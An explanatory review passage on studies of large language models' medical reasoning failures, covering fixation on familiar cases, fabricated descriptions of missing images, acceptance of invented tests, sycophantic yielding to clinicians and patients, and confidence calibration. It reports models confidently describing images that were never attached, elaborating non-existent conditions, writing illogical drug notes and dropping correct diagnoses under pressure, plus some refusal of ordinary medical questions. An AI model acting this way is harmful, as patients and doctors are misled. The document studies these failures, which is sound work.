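Other researchers kept the question the same but altered the story, using stories that almost certainly appear many times in models' training data. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025 and is described by Mount Sinai, the New York health system whose medical school took part. One item is an old riddle in which a boy is hurt in a car accident with his father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The altered version explicitly identifies the boy's father as the surgeon, so there is nothing to solve, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

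A second item starts from a standard dilemma in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers changed the text so that the parents had already agreed to the transfusion. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, advice that would have started a dispute with the parents if a hospital had followed it.

The same four researchers had described the pattern a year earlier in *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2024). They reported that even the reasoning model o1 did not consistently avoid it.

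These examples are convincing demonstrations because the altered text states the answer, but they are weaker as measurements. Mount Sinai's summary does not name the "several commercially available" models, describes those that erred only as "some" or "many", and gives no count of repeated runs. The riddle is also an extreme case because its wording barely varies between tellings. A model can match it almost sentence by sentence, which a patient's history rarely allows. A person who knows the riddle and skims the altered version might well answer "the mother" too.

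### Details that should not matter

Real consultations include many remarks that have no bearing on the illness, but exam questions rarely do. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, added such remarks to 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA. They removed the answer options and had a language model write ten irrelevant sentences for each case, on subjects such as hobbies, neighbours and travel plans. They scattered these between the original sentences, which should not change the diagnosis.

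All nine models tested got worse, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. The strongest, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 80.9% to 79.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72.6% to 70.5%. Neither of these last two drops was statistically significant. The published p-values are consistent with a test that counted three runs of each case as three separate cases, which exaggerates the evidence, and ignored the pairing of original and altered cases, which discards evidence. A small real effect of about two percentage points on the strongest models is plausible, since all nine models got worse.

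In follow-up runs on two of the weaker models, replacing the ten sentences with blank space of the same length barely changed accuracy, so the added length was not the problem. A single irrelevant sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about three points. Ten sentences in one block lowered accuracy less than ten scattered ones, perhaps because a block is easier to ignore.

In one case, an irrelevant detail led Llama to the wrong diagnosis. A 61-year-old man has failing kidneys and purple, mottled feet two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. The likely cause is cholesterol that the procedure knocked loose from an artery wall. One of the sentences added to the case is about his kitchen renovation, for which he chose the granite countertops himself. Because granite contains silica, Llama diagnosed a kidney crisis from scleroderma, a disease of the connective tissue, "due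 to silica exposure". The larger gpt-oss-120b dismissed the kitchen as irrelevant and gave the correct diagnosis.

Llama's mistake had some medical basis, because breathing silica dust is a risk factor for scleroderma, though choosing a countertop is not. The added sentence was therefore slightly more relevant than intended. A single clinician checked the added sentences in only 51 of the 512 cases and judged all of them harmless, so a few others with slight medical relevance may have gone unnoticed. That would make the measured falls a little too large.

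### Right answers without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on published cases that combine a short text with a medical image, first with the image and then without it. When the image was removed, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on cases from JAMA. Answering correctly without the image is not a flaw in itself, since the text may be enough for a diagnosis.

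The team then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among the five options should give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer.

The extra 18 points seem to come from the options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to exactly 20%, the rate expected by chance. So the model had been using the original set of diagnoses, either because it had seen that set before or because it had learned which wrong answers examiners tend to put with a given right one. Similarly, Cocchieri and colleagues found that on text-only questions, some models picked the right option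 more than half the time with the question hidden, when chance would give 25%.

A doctor would prefer GPT-4o's refusals to GPT-5's correct guesses, but the prompt told every model to reply only with an option. A model that guessed was following instructions, and a student in an exam would also guess.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 fields without attaching any image or instructing the models to pick an answer regardless. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from several kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It sometimes said that the image was normal or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.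 A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could get a cancer diagnosis from such a model.

Across six sets of image questions, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the images were missing and the prompt didn't mention it. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told there was no image and asked to guess than when it answered as though it had seen one. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray question set. On new questions from that set, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without seeing the X-rays. This result shows a flaw in the question set more than in the models, because the wording gives away many of the answers.

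Swapping an image is closer to the amputation case because the right answer should change. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the original image with one that matched an option that had been wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to revise their answers. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. It is also unclear from accuracy alone whether the wrong answers were the old diagnosis or a different one.

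### How Chen and colleagues built MedEinst

MedEinst records which wrong answer a model gives. Chen and colleagues built it from DDXPlus, a public set of computer-generated patients, and it contains 5,383 pairs of cases across 49 diseases. They kept only patients whose correct diagnosis and closest alternative had probabilities less than 0.5% apart in DDXPlus. A language model turned each patient's list of findings into a first-person account.

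Next, a model identified the phrase in the account that best supported the correct diagnosis over its rival. It replaced the phrase with a finding of similar weight from DDXPlus's list for the rival disease, rewriting only the sentence that contained it. The answer key now listed the rival as correct, though most of the account still fit the original diagnosis.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, with a fast pulse and low oxygen, and someone in his family has had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the original, he has had one himself, and the diagnosis in the answer key is pneumothorax. In the altered copy, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, and the diagnosis in the key is pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. Chen and colleagues' baseline model answered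 "pneumothorax" both times.

Their main measure, the bias trap rate, counts answers of this kind:

bias trap rate = pairs where the model gives the original diagnosis both times ÷ pairs where it gets the original case right

For every 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3 of the originals correctly. On the altered copies of those 54.3, it kept the old diagnosis in about 28.2, switched to the new one in 15.8, and gave a third diagnosis in 10.3. Its trap rate is 28.2 ÷ 54.3, or 52%. The rate excludes the other 45.7 pairs because a model that misses the original hasn't shown that it had a diagnosis to fixate on.

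### Are stronger models more fixated?

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more susceptible to these traps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the original cases but had trap rates of 52% and 61%, while several weaker models had lower rates. The proposed reason is that stronger models have learned the usual patterns so well that the patterns are harder to override.

The same breakdown for four models makes that conclusion less convincing. All but the last two columns are per 100 pairs:

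| Model | Original right | Old diagnosis kept | Corrected | Third diagnosis | Trap rate | Corrected, as a share of originals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 28.2 | 15.8 | 10.3 | 52% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 32.6 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 61% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 18.1 | 12.4 | 11.6 | 43% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 37% | 21% |

Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate of the fifteen individual models in the study, but it made the right correction less often than GPT-5 did. It avoided the trap mostly by giving a third diagnosis that was also wrong. Claude has a lower trap rate than GPT-5 for a similar reason, since both corrected the same share of their eligible cases. A low trap rate can therefore result from other wrong answers as well as from correct revisions.

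Gemini's result fits the idea of stronger habits, since it had one of the best scores on the originals and one of the lowest rates of correction. But Baichuan-M2, a medical model of moderate size, had the highest trap rate, at 66%. Across the fifteen models, the correlation between accuracy on the originals and the trap rate is about 0.5, which could be due to chance with so few models, and the two weakest models account for much of it. The figures do support the conclusion that stronger models still have the problem.

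### Missed, underweighted and explained away

Chen and colleagues also sorted the errors of three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, by how the written reasoning treated the altered detail. In "blindness", the reasoning never mentions the detail. In "underthinking", it mentions the detail but goes on to the familiar diagnosis without testing it. In "overthinking", it contains an invented reason why the detail fits the familiar diagnosis.

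For GPT-5, the shares were about 35% for passing over the detail, 43% for giving it too little weight and 22% for explaining it away. The paper describes the last two as shares of the cases in which the model mentioned the detail, but the three add up to 100%, so they are more likely shares of all its errors. If so, of the 28.2 trapped pairs in every 100, GPT-5 passed over the detail in about 10, gave it too little weight in 12 and explained it away in 6.

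The difference matters to anyone checking a model's work, because an invented mechanism looks like careful thought and is harder to catch than an omitted detail. A doctor reading the reasoning can spot the omission, but only if they have already noticed the detail. One limitation of these categories is that GPT-5 sorted the errors, including its own, although human experts checked a subset and largely agreed. Another is that the written reasoning only partly records how a model reached its answer, so a detail missing from the text may still have influenced the answer.

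### Is the new diagnosis always right?

A trap rate is reliable only if the answer key is correct, and the chest pain case gives some cause for doubt. A past thrombosis makes a clot in the lungs considerably more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in a young smoker with sharp chest pain and a family history of the condition. Most doctors would keep both diagnoses on the list and order a scan. This young man could easily have a pneumothorax, so that answer is defensible, but MedEinst counts it as a fixation error.

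The near ties also make the trap rate harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe the originals as typical presentations, yet they selected cases in which DDXPlus rates two diagnoses as almost equally likely, which may be why even GPT-5 got only 54% of them right. A model that ignored the altered detail and picked between the two diagnoses at random each time would get half the originals right and have a trap rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's figures, without being fixated on either diagnosis. GPT-5 is surely not choosing at random, but some of its repeated diagnoses, and some of its corrections, will be ordinary variation between runs. The only way to find out how many is to give it the same original twice.

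On the other hand, if the two diagnoses really start out equally likely, the altered cases should be easier than the originals, because swapping one finding should clearly favour one diagnosis. Suppose the removed finding favoured pneumothorax by three to one and the new one favours embolism by three to one. The odds then move from even to nine to one for embolism. By this argument, keeping the old diagnosis in half of the altered cases is a serious failure. But the argument depends on DDXPlus's probabilities being realistic, and few doctors would consider the two diagnoses equally likely in the original chest pain case.

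Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the pairs, and a pair went into the test if at least two of them approved the new diagnosis. All three also took the test. The judges knew the intended answer and were asked whether the altered account made it "a plausible and likely diagnosis". A case can meet that standard while the old diagnosis remains just as likely, so these checks do not show that the new diagnosis is the better answer.

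Four experienced physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the diagnoses were appropriate, and 96.1% passed. If the unreviewed pairs are equally good, about 150 of them are faulty, far too few to produce trap rates around 50%. This review is the best evidence in the test's favour. Still, it is easier to agree that a proposed diagnosis is appropriate than to reach it unaided. Models in the metformin study similarly endorsed facts that they then failed to use. Chen and colleagues do not report how doctors score on the test.

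The patients are also noticeably artificial. The young man's pain is "heartbreaking" and "a knife stroke", and he rates how precisely he can locate it as 2 out of 10. Real patients offer fewer such ratings and more context. A real doctor could also ask the young man when he had his thrombosis and whether he still takes anything for it.

### Why MedEinst and the mARC-QA retest disagree

In the January 2026 retest of mARC-QA, several newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as physicians. Shidara and colleagues suggested that such models may be less prone to fixation than people. In MedEinst, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis in 61% of the cases where it could have been trapped.

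Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The retest counted right answers, and by that measure a strong model also does well on MedEinst, where GPT-5 got both cases in a pair right more often than any of the other fourteen individual models. GPT-5 looks worse on the trap rate, which excludes pairs whose original case the model got wrong and counts a third diagnosis as avoiding the trap. "Stronger" also has different meanings in the two studies. The retest compared new models with those of a year earlier, while MedEinst compared models of different sizes and specialities at roughly the same time.

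The decisive facts differ even more. The missing brain in mARC-QA makes the familiar answer impossible, so a model that detects it has little else to consider. A past thrombosis is an unremarkable item in a long list of findings, and it only makes a diagnosis more or less likely. Both results could be correct if newer models have become much better at spotting contradictions but are still poor at changing a diagnosis in response to one modest piece of evidence.

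The permitted answers also matter. Many mARC-QA questions let the model choose to seek more information, as a careful doctor would want to for the young man with chest pain. MedEinst requires a diagnosis, so a model that had become more cautious could not show it. Exposure to the published questions may also have raised the retest scores, which could explain some of the disagreement.

The most useful next step would be to give MedEinst pairs to doctors who haven't seen the answer key. If they also diagnosed pneumothorax in about half of the altered cases like this one, the key would be mainly at fault. If they nearly always changed their diagnosis, the trap rates would measure a real weakness in the models.

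## Cases with false statements or pressure from the user

In mARC-QA and MedEinst, all the information about the patient is accurate, and the difficulty is in using it. Other researchers put an error into the user's message and check whether the model detects it.

Suppose the woman with calf pain after a flight has both legs, and a clot is causing the pain. Her doctor might tell the model that her "serum neurostatin" is raised, although no such blood test exists. He might ask for a note telling her to stop taking Tylenol and use acetaminophen instead, although Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. Or he might say that she has pulled a muscle. To catch the invented test, the model has to detect that the term is unfamiliar. To catch the Tylenol error, it only has to combine facts it already has. The muscle diagnosis is harder to handle because it is plausible, so the model has to weigh it against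 the evidence.

### An invented test in the notes

Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and others published an experiment on invented facts in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They wrote fictional cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* reports that they tested six models on 300 cases, with inventions such as "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Error rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models, which often confidently explained conditions that do not exist.

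The team then added one line to the prompt, warning that the information might be inaccurate. Klang says this cut the errors "nearly in half".

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding one prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, which would be 23 of 300 cases.

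Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5's errors, since one added prompt was enough to make it doubt the same invented details. But the prompt may have made it doubt unfamiliar terms in general. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned every rare test would have got a perfect score.

How much that matters depends on how common such errors are in practice. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 real notes contain a meaningless term. At GPT-5's rates, the added prompt would prevent about 6 errors. If it also made the model question a genuine medical test in 2% of the other 990 notes, it would cause about 20 needless queries. That might be worthwhile, since a doctor can answer most queries quickly, but finding out would require also testing the model on real but rare terms.

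Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, ran a similar test in orthodontics. In May and June 2026 they put 100 questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Forty-five of the questions contained something made up, such as a non-existent bracket system for braces. By the paper's classification, 26.7% of replies to those questions contained an error that could change treatment, compared with 1.8% of replies to the rest.

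The scoring rules explain part of that contrast. Most of the serious errors were "fabricated protocols", a label that a reply could receive only if the question contained an invention. The 26.7% is also an average that includes questions about invented people and references, where an error could rarely count as serious. One of the paper's sensitivity checks is more informative, finding that 57 of 65 long replies to the kinds of invention that could count as a fabricated protocol contained no expression of doubt.

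Even that figure may be somewhat too high, because the scoring relied on a fixed list of 36 phrase patterns to detect doubt. A reply that flatly denied the invention's existence could have counted as an error if its wording matched none of them. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed doubt in 42.2% of its replies to the 45 questions and Llama 3.3 in 8.9%.

All of these models are well behind the strongest ones of December 2026, but the results show that the weakness persisted in some widely used models after GPT-4o. GPT-5's higher rate is a reason not to assume that each new release reduces the weakness.

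### False advice in a real discharge note

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes the original 300-case experiment as one that does not mimic the real world, because the misrepresentation is intentional. Few doctors would write "serum neurostatin" in a chart, but real charts do contain false statements. Doctors mistype drug names, and software copies old mistakes into new notes.

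In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar, Klang and others took real discharge summaries from a hospital database and added one false recommendation to each. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note about bleeding from an inflamed esophagus advised patients to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Mount Sinai reports that the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

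A model has to compare the milk advice with what it has learned about treating such bleeding, because the advice contains no unfamiliar word that would reveal the error.

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that the wording around a false claim also affected whether models accepted it. Compared with neutral wording, most fallacious arguments made models less likely to accept the claim, perhaps because a bad argument is a warning sign. Appeals to authority made them more likely to accept it, which is a concern for hospital use, where much of what a model reads comes from doctors.

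### Asking for a note that makes no sense

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Shan Chen, Danielle Bitterman and others almost entirely ruled out ignorance as a cause of wrong answers. They first checked that five models could match brand-name drugs to their generic names, which the models always did. They then made 50 requests that treated a drug's two names as different drugs. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* gives an example in which the user says Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead.

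People who followed that advice would face the same risk of side effects from the active ingredient. The three GPT models still wrote the note every time. A Llama model complied least often, 42% of the time, but its designers had meant it to withhold medical advice, so some of its refusals may reflect general caution about medicine.

The researchers also changed the prompt in two ways. They told the model that it could reject an illogical request, and to recall the relevant medical facts first. With both changes, the GPT models refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. The Llama models also improved, though one sometimes refused without a proper explanation.

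Further training had an even stronger effect. After it, two models refused 99% to 100% of the illogical requests. The team reports that they did not also start to refuse reasonable ones. The models' scores on ten tests of general and medical knowledge also held up.

This is the clearest reasoning failure of the three kinds of error, because the model can identify the names as the same drug and needs no other information to detect the problem. It resembles the metformin case, in which a model confirmed a danger when asked about it and then ignored it, but the cause may be different. In the Tylenol case, the user asks for a piece of writing rather than for a judgment on whether the advice is sound, and developers train models to carry out such requests. Permission to refuse probably helped by changing how the model interpreted its task.

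Switching to a generic version would be sensible if the side effects came from a contaminated batch or a coating used only in the branded tablets. A careful pharmacist would ask what caused them before writing anything, but the GPT models complied without asking.

### Insistent patients and unsafe orders

Users can also put pressure on a model without stating anything false. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with simulated emergency patients who pressed for inappropriate care. The three scenarios came from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments. Over 1,875 encounters, some models never gave in and others always did, so language models do not inevitably yield to an insistent patient.

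A Mount Sinai-led study tested how 20 models respond to orders that conflict with a patient's safety. The models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions, sometimes with a short reminder to verify the order or refer it to someone else. The reminder lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*).

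*LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, a preprint that appears to describe the same study, says each case had a neutral version and six versions with social pressure. The researchers modelled the pressure on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told people to give what they believed were electric shocks. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites the result as a rise in harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16% under pressure. If these figures are comparable, the reminder cancelled most of the pressure's effect but left the harmful choices that models made even without pressure.

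The study's "more than 10 million outputs" covered only about 150 distinct situations, because they came from 601 cases, 501 of which were variants of 50 templates. In roughly a fifth of the groups of ten repeated runs, the type of answer changed at least once, so a single safe answer is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same order next time.

### A colleague's list with the diagnosis missing

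Doctors who consult a model often already have a diagnosis in mind. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors share that diagnosis with the model. The team, from Stanford, Microsoft and other institutions, used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test eight models in 21 settings. The settings differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering.

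The researchers gave each model every case alone, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with a faulty list. They made the faulty list by deleting the correct diagnosis and replacing the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed each model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. Each model answered each version of a case 20 times.

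The models' lists moved towards the expert's despite that instruction. The share of replies with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the equivalent share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

The team measured accuracy as how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the model's list. The expert's list raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the faulty list lowered it by 5.4. The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a program that copied it would have been right every time. The faulty list only left the diagnosis out, and models could still find it in the case. The two figures therefore don't show that a doctor's input helps about four times as much as it hurts.

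A second opinion is most valuable when the doctor has missed something, so the faulty list is the more important test. GPT-5 with reasoning switched off included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and 65.1% after seeing the faulty list, which omitted it. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5's rate fell less with more reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pattern.

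Experts had seriously considered the diagnoses left on the faulty list, so a model could lose accuracy even by repeating plausible diagnoses. One possible cause is that the prompt asked for three to seven diagnoses, so each one a model copied from the doctor left less room for its own.

Lopez and colleagues also used 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps that 28 real clinicians had submitted in an earlier study of six cases. In 25 of these sets, the clinician had missed the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. After seeing the other 67, GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 79.4% of replies, up from 8.3%. For next steps, the figure rose from 12.6% to 75.2%. The team reports that accuracy changed in much the same way as on the published cases. These lists are more natural than edited ones, but the results are weak evidence about newer models, because the team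 tested only GPT-4o on them, and it had also lost the most accuracy on the published cases.

### Harmful suggestions and a doctor's stated doubt

Clinicians rated how much harm each next step on the faulty lists could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps rated as potentially fatal in at least one of 20 runs, and 29.6% in more than half of its runs. Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1% in at least one of 20 runs.

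Gemini's lists contained harmful steps almost as often when it was not shown a clinician's list as when it was, with a difference of at most about half a percentage point. Most of what the paper calls echoing by Gemini was therefore probably its own advice, and hiding the doctor's opinion would not solve that problem.

The team then tried adding a statement of doubt to the doctor's message, which began "I am not confident in my reasoning". In the three models tested (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), this restored the accuracy lost to the faulty list and kept the benefit of the expert's list. Doctors often don't know when they are wrong, but software could add the statement to every message, since it did no harm when the list was right. The statement was less effective against dangerous advice, as it did not consistently reduce how many of the potentially fatal steps GPT-5 repeated.

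### Arguing with the model

In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose one diagnosis and then argued with it. If the model was wrong, the simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis. If it was right, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Here are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Gave up the right diagnosis | Difference in percentage points |
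|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 19 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 41 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 20 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5 |

A model that judged arguments well would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. GPT-4o and Llama agreed with almost any argument. With reasoning, GPT-5 and Qwen rarely gave up a right answer, but they also rarely accepted a correction. A test that used only wrong arguments would make this resistance look like a safety improvement.

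GPT-5 without reasoning has the largest difference between the columns, but that doesn't show that reasoning made the model worse at judging arguments. With reasoning, it may make fewer initial errors, and those that remain may be on harder cases. A fair comparison would use the same cases and the same initial errors.

Giving up a right diagnosis can also be reasonable. Suppose a model gives the calf pain a 60% chance of being a clot and a 30% chance of being a muscle injury, and a doctor who has examined the leg argues that it is a muscle injury. If doctors make that argument three times as often when the cause is a muscle injury as when it is a clot, the odds change from two to one for a clot to three to two for a muscle injury. The model should then switch, even if this patient turns out to have a clot. The published experts had found the wrong diagnoses in the table hard to dismiss, so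 some switching is defensible.

That defence does not apply to GPT-4o, which also switched in 78.5% of runs when the clinician argued for a diagnosis that no expert would have listed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave no reasons (73.9% of runs) than when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, though they did not test this.

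### When accepting a premise is a mistake

Doctors also trust the chart, since they don't have time to confirm every blood result themselves. A doctor who saw "serum neurostatin" might reasonably assume that it was a new test or one that another hospital uses. The researchers report no such trial with doctors, so there is no human rate to compare with GPT-5's 65%.

A doctor who had never heard of the test could reasonably accept the result for the time being, but could not explain what a raised level means. Inventing an explanation is an error, whether a doctor or a model does it. The 65% includes both replies that adopted the invented detail and replies that elaborated on it. A reply that mentioned the strange result in passing and still diagnosed the clot would do much less harm than one that based the diagnosis on it.

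A good answer about the woman's calf would say that the model does not recognise serum neurostatin and ask where the result came from. It would add that, even without the result, a clot is likely enough to justify an ultrasound scan before anyone replies. If her doctor favoured a pulled muscle, the answer would explain which findings support each diagnosis and that the scan could decide between them. Refusing to discuss the case would avoid endorsing the invented test but leave the clot untreated, so a score that counts only accepted falsehoods would wrongly reward refusal.

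## Measurements of how confidence relates to correctness

A model's confidence can help a doctor decide which answers to check, but only if the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Researchers call this property discrimination, and a model can have it without being well calibrated, and vice versa.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 60% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Model B gives 99% for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.4%, but a doctor who knew this pattern could find every error. Model C gives 90% for five right answers and one wrong one, and 70% for one right answer and three wrong ones.

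The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Random confidence figures give about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Model C has 24 pairs (6 × 4). The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them, the same in 8 and a lower one in 1, so the AUROC is (15 + 4) ÷ 24 = 0.79. Model A scores 0.5 and model B scores 1.

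### Small gaps between right and wrong answers

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. These were 655 licensing questions from five specialties, each in its original wording and two rewordings. For each question, the models divided 100 percentage points of confidence among the four options.

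The team reports that average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 points between right and wrong answers, depending on the model, with GPT-4o showing the largest gap. In their table, however, Llama-3-70B has a gap of 5.9 points. Four of the 12 models, including the one with the 0.6-point gap, were on average more confident when they were wrong.

GPT-4o's confidence varied by about 15 points from answer to answer, so a gap of 5.4 points is small. If the confidence scores were roughly normally distributed, its AUROC would be about 0.60, much closer to model A's than to model C's.

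Weaker models were more confident. Qwen2-7B averaged 76% confidence and got 46% of the questions right, while GPT-4o averaged 63% and got 74% right. GPT-4o was therefore underconfident overall, but its confidence differed little between its right and wrong answers.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker link between confidence and answer quality. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 2,000 simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades. The correlation was at most 0.124, where 0 means no relationship. Of the 146 answers that contained clinically significant misinformation, 129 had a confidence rating of 8 or more.

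Nearly all the answers, right or wrong, had a confidence of 8 or more, though. The published rates imply that about 97% of Claude's answers were in this range, but only 16 of its 26 serious errors. The other 10 were among the remaining 3% of its answers. Confidence below 8 was therefore a useful warning from Claude, but it was so rare that the correlation obscures this. A doctor who checked only the answers below 8 would still have missed 16 serious errors.

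Neither team asked doctors to rate their own confidence. Outside medicine, *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports that people predicted on average that they would get 11.2 questions right and got 11.5, while ChatGPT predicted 17.1 and got 13.8. The typical person's prediction was off by 3.5 questions, about the same as ChatGPT's 3.4, but people's errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the average, while ChatGPT tended to overestimate its score.

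### Stated confidence, word probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers commonly estimate a model's confidence from how often its answers to the same question agree, or from the probabilities it assigns to each word as it writes its answer, instead of asking it for a confidence figure.

A comparison of all three measures used about 700 open-ended questions on diagnosis and treatment, with physicians marking the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Sample consistency over 15 runs was usually best at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.56 to 0.75 for treatment, depending on the model. However, stated confidence was best for Llama 3 on diagnosis, and word probabilities were best for Llama 2 on treatment. Stated confidence was consistently too high.

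The result also depended on how the researchers decided whether two answers agreed. Software that scored the similarity of the texts was best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but most of its scores fell between 0.8 and 1, so a doctor could not read them as probabilities. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers was slightly worse for ranking but better calibrated.

Measuring sample consistency requires many runs at a temperature above zero, because at zero the answers varied too little to compare. This supports the earlier suspicion that the mARC-QA study, which used a temperature of zero where possible, overstated the models' confidence. The ranking of the three measures may be out of date, because stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better in the newer model of each family than in the older one, while word probabilities did so worse.

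A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked GPT-4o for one confidence figure per answer on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model looked overconfident, with an average confidence of 91% and 78% of its answers correct. In the test by Omar and colleagues, it looked underconfident, getting a similar share right with an average confidence of only 63%. The questions were different, but Omar and colleagues also had the model divide 100 points among four options, which may have led it to leave some points for the options it didn't choose.

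### MetaMedQA

In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues tested whether language models can identify questions that they cannot answer correctly from the options given. Models that did well on standard questions often failed to identify missing answers, unanswerable questions and gaps in their own knowledge. From this, the researchers concluded that language models lack the metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking) needed for reliable medical reasoning.

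*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) describes MetaMedQA, a test of 1,373 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question has four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The correct choice is an ordinary option in 1,096 questions, "None of the above" in 115, and "I don't know or cannot answer" in 162. The test includes malformed questions and 100 questions about an organ that does not exist.

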